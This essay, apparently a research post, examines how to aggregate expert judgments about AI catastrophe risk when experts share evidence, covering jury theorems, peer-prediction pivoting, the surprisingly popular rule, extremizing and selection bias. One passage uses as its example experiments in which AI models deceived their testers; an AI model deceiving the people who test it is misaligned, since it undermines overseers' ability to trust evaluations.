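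Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else. One person judges the sex of chickens from how they move their heads, and millions of others judge it from how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the one person judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, it is about equally likely to be either. The millions have all used the same fallible method, so together they count as one opinion, even if each discovered the method separately.

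Barnett proposes judging agreement by whether we could have predicted it. If we were certain that Chad would give the same answer as Beth, his answer teaches us nothing new, but it does teach us something if he might have found a mistake and given a different one. This test is useful for experts on AI risk. A researcher's endorsement of an argument adds information if they would have publicly rejected it after finding a flaw, but not if they would have endorsed it anyway because everyone in the office does.

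Philosophers on both sides of the debate about disagreement can accept that the number of people who share an opinion means little unless they reached it independently. Some think people should move toward the views of equally reliable critics who have seen the same evidence, and others think someone who has read the evidence correctly should keep their view. Barnett quotes Thomas Kelly, from the second camp, as writing that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Kelly (2006) also points out that disagreement need not trouble us if our critics lack evidence that we have. When everyone has the same evidence, we can't dismiss disagreement for that reason, and a further opinion can only help to show how the evidence should be read.

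### A jury with one body of evidence

Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the chance that a jury's majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows, provided that each juror is right more often than not and the jurors' errors are independent. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004), Franz Dietrich and Christian List replaced the assumption of independent errors with the more realistic one that jurors all see the same evidence and only their readings of it are independent.

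If each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence correctly, the majority of a large jury will almost certainly do so. But the evidence may be misleading, for example because a witness lied convincingly or an innocent person was at the scene. So as the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence points to the truth.

Suppose the evidence points to the truth 80% of the time, and each juror has a 70% chance of reading it correctly. A single juror is then right 62% of the time, either by correctly reading accurate evidence (0.8 × 0.7 = 56%) or by misreading misleading evidence (0.2 × 0.3 = 6%). The table compares these jurors with equally accurate jurors whose errors are fully independent.

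| Jurors | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |
| 1,001 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

Unanimous juries can be wrong, and this is much more likely when their members' judgments are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, whose answers depend on a common term and a private term. If the advisers are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. If the correlation is 0.2, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5, about once in 66. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't distinguish these cases from those in which all 14 are right.

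In the model of experts' estimates, even a crowd that found exactly θ, the estimate the evidence supports, could be wrong about the outcome. A shared error, c, makes matters worse because the experts' readings are no longer independent. If all the experts have learned the same faulty way of interpreting a certain kind of experiment, a large crowd will settle on θ + c instead of θ.

Suppose a hundred researchers separately check an argument based on experiments in which AI models deceived their testers. If 95 of them conclude that the argument follows from the results, their agreement is some evidence that it does, because a careless slip is unlikely to explain it. But the models may have behaved that way only because of an oddity in the testers' instructions. In that case, all 95 may have correctly read misleading evidence, and another hundred readers would probably agree with them.

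A second team that repeated the experiments with different models and instructions would help more. If each set of results has an 80% chance of pointing to the truth, independently of the other, then two sets that both point to danger raise the probability of danger from 50% to 94%. If everyone reads only the first set, the probability can't rise above 80%, however many people read it. Some arguments about AI catastrophe concern systems that nobody has built, so there may be no second experiment to run yet.

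## Can asking experts to predict each other remove the shared error?

A survey can ask respondents for a peer prediction, a forecast of what the other respondents will answer, as well as their own estimates. The estimates alone can't reveal a shared error, but peer predictions can expose part of it, as long as respondents have some idea which of their evidence everyone else also has.

### The shared-information problem

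Suppose each member of a large crowd sees a public signal, such as a famous report, and a private signal. The private signals differ from person to person but are right on average. Each is as informative as the public one, so everyone sensibly answers with the average of the two.

On an arbitrary scale, let the truth be 8 and the public signal 20. The private signals average 8, so the average answer is 14, halfway between the two. It is off by 6, which is half of the public signal's error. Peker (2022) explains in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* that a larger crowd doesn't help, because every additional answer also includes the public signal. The error of 6 behaves like the shared error, c, although nobody in the crowd has reasoned badly.

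Someone who could see all the private signals would almost ignore the public one, because thousands of private signals together are much better evidence. But experts report only estimates that mix their private signal with the public one.

Giving some people more weight than others doesn't solve this. Satopää points out that any weight on a forecast applies to both its shared and private parts. Every answer in the example is half public signal, so any weighted average with weights chosen in advance is also half public signal.

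Satopää thinks an average can give shared information the right weight and private information too little, so it is not quite accurate to say, as people often do, that an average counts shared information too many times. Suppose two experts start from even odds. They share evidence that adds 1 to their log-odds, and independent private evidence adds 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other. Their answers are 1.6 and 1.4. Someone with all the evidence would reach 2.0, but every weighted average lies between 1.4 and 1.6. Weights that add up to more than 100% would get closer to 2.0 but would count the shared evidence more than once.

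Averages work well when everyone has much the same information and it is good. At a country fair in Plymouth in 1906, 787 people who had all looked at the same ox guessed its weight. Their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

### Pivoting

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes pivoting, a method that uses peer predictions to separate the public signal from the private ones.

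A respondent whose private signal is 8 answers 14. To predict the other answers, this person must guess the private signals other people saw, and the best guess is the respondent's own estimate of the truth, 14. The respondent therefore expects the others to answer (20 + 14)/2 = 17 on average. The average peer prediction across the crowd is also 17.

The peer predictions are closer to the public signal than the answers are, because people use that signal in their own answer and again when they guess what others think. The gap between 14 and 17 therefore shows which way the public signal has pulled the crowd. Pivoting moves the average answer in the opposite direction.

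Palley and Soll's cautious version, the minimal pivot, moves it by the size of the gap, from 14 to 11. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, moves it twice as far:

3 × average answer − 2 × average peer prediction = 3 × 14 − 2 × 17 = 8

This neutral pivot is exactly right here because people gave equal weight to the two signals. The table shows what happens with other weights.

| Weight on the private signal | Average answer | Average peer prediction | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
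|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 19.25 | 14.75 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 14 | 17 | 11 | 8 |
| 75% | 11 | 13.25 | 8.75 | 6.5 |

If a proportion p of the crowd has private signals and gives them a weight of w, the exact correction is the gap divided by pw. An organiser rarely knows p or w. For the neutral pivot, Rilling chose to double the gap because this is the largest fixed multiple that is never worse than the plain average, whatever p and w are. In a large crowd, doubling the gap multiplies the average's error by 1 − 2pw, which always lies between −1 and 1. If every value of p and w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the neutral pivot beats the minimal pivot about 94% of the time and corrects too little about 85% of the time.

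These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The private signals must be right on average, and their errors must be independent. Respondents must know which information is public and roughly how much weight others give it. Their reporting errors must also cancel out, which requires a reasonably large crowd. When Rilling drew crowds of about five people from real data, the neutral pivot did badly.

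### How well pivoting has worked

Rilling tested both versions on 12 sets of questions with known answers. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for eight of those sets. The units differ between rows.

| What people estimated | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
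| Biased coins, everyone sees private flips | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
| Biased coins, some people see private flips | 12.77 | 10.74 | 9.36 |
| Biased coins, some people see the same extra flips | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.54 |
| Basketball winners, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| Science statements, easiest | 0.319 | 0.274 | 0.238 |
| Science statements, hardest | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.422 |

The neutral pivot beat the plain average on all 12 sets, although on two of them the difference could easily be chance. The improvement varied a lot. With the coins, where the experimenters controlled who saw what, the error fell by 27% to 30% when people's extra flips were private, but by only 8% when the better-informed people had all seen the same extra flips. A field whose members share a reading list resembles the second case, because any error in what they share doesn't cancel.

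Rilling also worked out, with hindsight, which multiple of the gap would have been best for each set. It ranged from 1.5 to 7.8 and was above 2 on nine of the 12 sets. But even the best multiple would have reduced the error on the calorie questions by only 16%, so no pivot could have removed most of that error.

Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most with coins that were close to fair and least with coins that nearly always landed the same way. Both the answers and the peer predictions had shifted towards 50%, perhaps because people already believed that coins are fair. Many estimates of AI catastrophe are 5% or lower, so the pivot may help less with them too.

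### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) applies similar logic to votes. Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes because they knew it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Yes voters expected nearly everybody to agree with them, and no voters expected to be in the minority, so the average predicted share of yes votes was higher than the actual share. The paper's rule is to pick the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which here is no.

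The rule works because people who are unsure of the correct answer predict a vote between the ones they would expect if it were yes and if it were no. If 60% would vote yes when the correct answer is no, and 90% when it is yes, the predictions fall between 60% and 90%. An actual yes vote of 60% is then lower than predicted, which points to no.

Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, and made only 14% fewer on a set of general knowledge questions.

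Prelec and colleagues also asked art professionals to guess the prices of paintings and other works. The professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

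So correcting for shared information can raise a crowd's estimate of AI catastrophe as well as lower it. If everyone lowers their estimate because most predicted disasters never happen, a majority vote or an average may count that one reason too heavily, as it did with the art.

### Extremizing

Extremizing pushes an average probability away from 50%, on the theory that forecasters with different private evidence would be more confident if they could pool it. The usual formula raises the odds to a power. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd when past performance is unknown* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses a power of 2.5, taken from an earlier study of geopolitical forecasts. This turns 60% into 73%, and 25% into 6%.

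Martinie and colleagues compared several methods on 500 true-or-false science statements, the same ones that Rilling later used. On a scale from 0 to 100, extremizing improved the plain average's score by about 0.4 points, the minimal pivot improved it by 2.4, and the two together improved it by 3.2. Their own method did best, improving the score by 6.6 after extremizing. It gives more weight to people whose answers are far from what they predict their peers will answer, since those people probably have more private information.

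Extremizing is especially risky for estimates of AI catastrophe because 50% may be the wrong point to push away from. In Satopää's theory, an average is too close to the estimate someone with no particular evidence would give. Suppose that estimate is 1% and the experts average 25%. Pushing the average away from 1% by the same factor of 2.5 gives 98%, whereas pushing it away from 50% gives 6%. The formula doesn't determine which starting point is right, and experts on AI risk disagree about it.

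### What selection does to these methods

Pivoting assumes that private signals are right on average, which may not be true in a self-selected field. Suppose the people who enter the field have private signals that average 14 instead of 8, and that they ignore this in their own answers and peer predictions. The figures below come from the simple model with equal weights, not from a survey.

The field's average answer is (20 + 14)/2 = 17, which is 9 too high. The public signal accounts for 6 of this and selection for 3. The average peer prediction is (20 + 17)/2 = 18.5, so the neutral pivot gives

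3 × 17 − 2 × 18.5 = 14

This is 6 too high, and all the remaining error comes from selection. With equal weights, the neutral pivot always equals the average private signal. It therefore removes the public signal's error, but it also doubles the selection bias from 3 to 6, because mixing in the public signal had halved the bias in the private ones.

The estimate still improved in this case, from 9 too high to 6 too high. Whether pivoting a selected field helps depends on how wrong the public signal was.

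| Public signal (truth is 8) | Average answer | Average peer prediction | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 18.5 | 14 |
| 8 | 11 | 9.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 14 |

In the middle row, the public signal is correct, and pivoting doubles the error from 3 to 6. In the bottom row, the errors in the public signal and the entrants' average private signal cancel, so the plain average is exactly right and pivoting introduces an error. When both errors go in the same direction, pivoting helps only if the public signal is further from the truth than the average private signal.

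The other methods have the same weakness. Extremizing multiplies the log-odds by a factor a, including any bias they contain, so setting a to 2.5 turns a selection bias of 2.63 into one of about 6.6. Martinie and colleagues give more weight to people with strong private signals, who may be the people a field recruited because they were worried.

Selection into the field can reverse the result of the surprisingly popular rule. Suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question about AI danger is no. In the population, 30% vote yes, but 60% would if the right answer were yes. People know both figures and start from even odds. On average, they predict that 44% will vote yes. Fewer do, so no is surprisingly popular and the rule picks the right answer. Now suppose yes voters are three times as likely as no voters to enter the field. In the field, 56% vote yes, but members who ignore selection predict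 46% on average, so the rule picks yes.

Any remedy that gives private parts more weight therefore needs either an unselected sample or a correction for selection, and the correction must be the right size. If a reader knows that selection raised the field's answers by 3, they should subtract 6 after pivoting. Subtracting only 3 would leave an estimate of 11 instead of 8.

Respondents could also make the correction themselves. Suppose members know that their colleagues' private signals run 6 too high but don't apply this to their own. Their average answer is still 17, but they now expect colleagues' private signals to average 17 + 6 = 23, so their peer predictions rise to 21.5. The neutral pivot becomes 3 × 17 − 2 × 21.5 = 8, which is correct. If they also corrected their own answers, the average answer would be 14 and the average peer prediction 17, and the pivot would again be 8. So the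 pivot is correct if the peer predictions allow for selection by the right amount, whether or not members correct their own answers. If members allowed for only half of it, the pivot would be 11.

### Peer predictions in surveys about AI

In its 2022 persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. It wanted to test whether skill at predicting other people is an early sign of who makes reliable long-range forecasts. The institute's announcement of the results does not include a pivoted estimate of the risk from AI.

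It does report that the participants who were best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Peker's theory gives some reason to take this seriously. In the example without selection, the average answer is 14. Someone who predicts exactly 14 must have answered 8, the true value, because the average of 20 and 8 is 14. By that logic, the tournament's average was too high.

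But a simpler explanation is that superforecasters, who gave lower estimates than experts, may also have been better at predicting other people because they practise forecasting. Selection is a problem here too. In the field where the average answer is 17, the person who predicts that average exactly has answered 14, so the best peer predictor has the same bias as the pivot.

The experts who joined the tournament probably differed considerably from those who didn't. A commenter on the announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project were especially open to unorthodox ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for extinction this century. The commenter proposed recruiting university staff and doctoral students who work on other subjects and would find taking part just as strange, but recognised that those who agreed might still be unusual.

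Anyone who pivots these data should also use the peer predictions that participants made before they saw one another's forecasts. Once people have read their team's numbers, they make peer predictions mostly from memory, and we can learn little about which information everyone shares from how far those predictions are from the average answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute initially misreported the panel's 23% for the rapid scenario as the chance of rapid progress.

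A comment on *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a forum post from November 2025, illustrates the difference between a share of votes and a probability. In its example, two people expect 30% of panellists to choose the slow scenario. One is 51% sure of that figure and the other is 99% sure, but both should answer 30%.

Experts with very different beliefs about AI can also make the same prediction about the panel. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 95% of panellists to choose that scenario if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. This expert predicts that 23% of the panel will choose it overall. Another expert gives rapid progress only a 5% chance but trusts the panel less, expecting 80% to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. This expert also predicts 23%.

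One advantage of the panel question is that the institute can score the answers in 2030 by polling the panel. But nobody can pivot them, because pivoting needs each person's own estimate and a prediction of the others' estimates of the same thing at the same time. The panel question asks only for a prediction of a vote that people will cast after seeing what happened. To get data suitable for pivoting, the institute would have to ask panellists for their own probability of a catastrophe and for the average probability they expect the rest of the panel to give.

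### From trivia to catastrophe

Suppose the panel did answer both questions, with an average estimate of 5% and an average peer prediction of 8%. On the percentage scale, the neutral pivot would be 3 × 5 − 2 × 8 = −1%, which is impossible. Rilling moved such results to the nearest possible value. In log-odds, the same calculation gives 1.9%. The result also depends heavily on the multiple, ranging from 2.4% with the lowest of the multiples that would have been best in Rilling's tests to 0.1% with the highest. We can't look up the truth about catastrophe to see which multiple works, as we can for trivia and calories.

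A mistaken belief about colleagues would distort the estimate as much as a bad choice of multiple. If journalists mostly quote the gloomiest researchers, experts may all overestimate how worried their colleagues are. Their peer predictions would then be too high, and the pivot would lower the estimate for a reason unrelated to AI. In the original example, raising the average peer prediction from 17 to 20 lowers the neutral pivot from 8 to 2.

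Paying experts for honest answers is also a problem. Peker shows that honesty is in people's interest if organisers pay them according to what happens, but this can't work for human extinction because nobody would be left to pay. Prelec and colleagues suggest the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards people for predicting their peers' answers accurately and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. It could work for catastrophe because the rewards don't depend on the outcome, but it encourages people to report what they believe, and those beliefs may still be wrong.

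The most serious difficulty is that the private signals may contain the same mistake as the public one. Someone who knows about Harrisburg has learned a fact that contradicts the popular assumption, but AI safety researchers may interpret their own experiments using the same argument that has misled everyone. If that raises the average private signal to 20, the answers and peer predictions also average 20, and the pivot is 20 as well. Prelec and colleagues accept this limit, writing that if the evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

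Peer predictions can remove only errors that come from public information and that people's private evidence contradicts. Researchers could measure how common such errors are in forecasts of AI progress by asking people for their own forecasts and their predictions of others' forecasts, on questions that resolve within a year or two. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's scores on several tests. If pivoting raised forecasts like these towards the actual results, that would be a reason to try it on questions about danger, preferably with a random sample of AI researchers.
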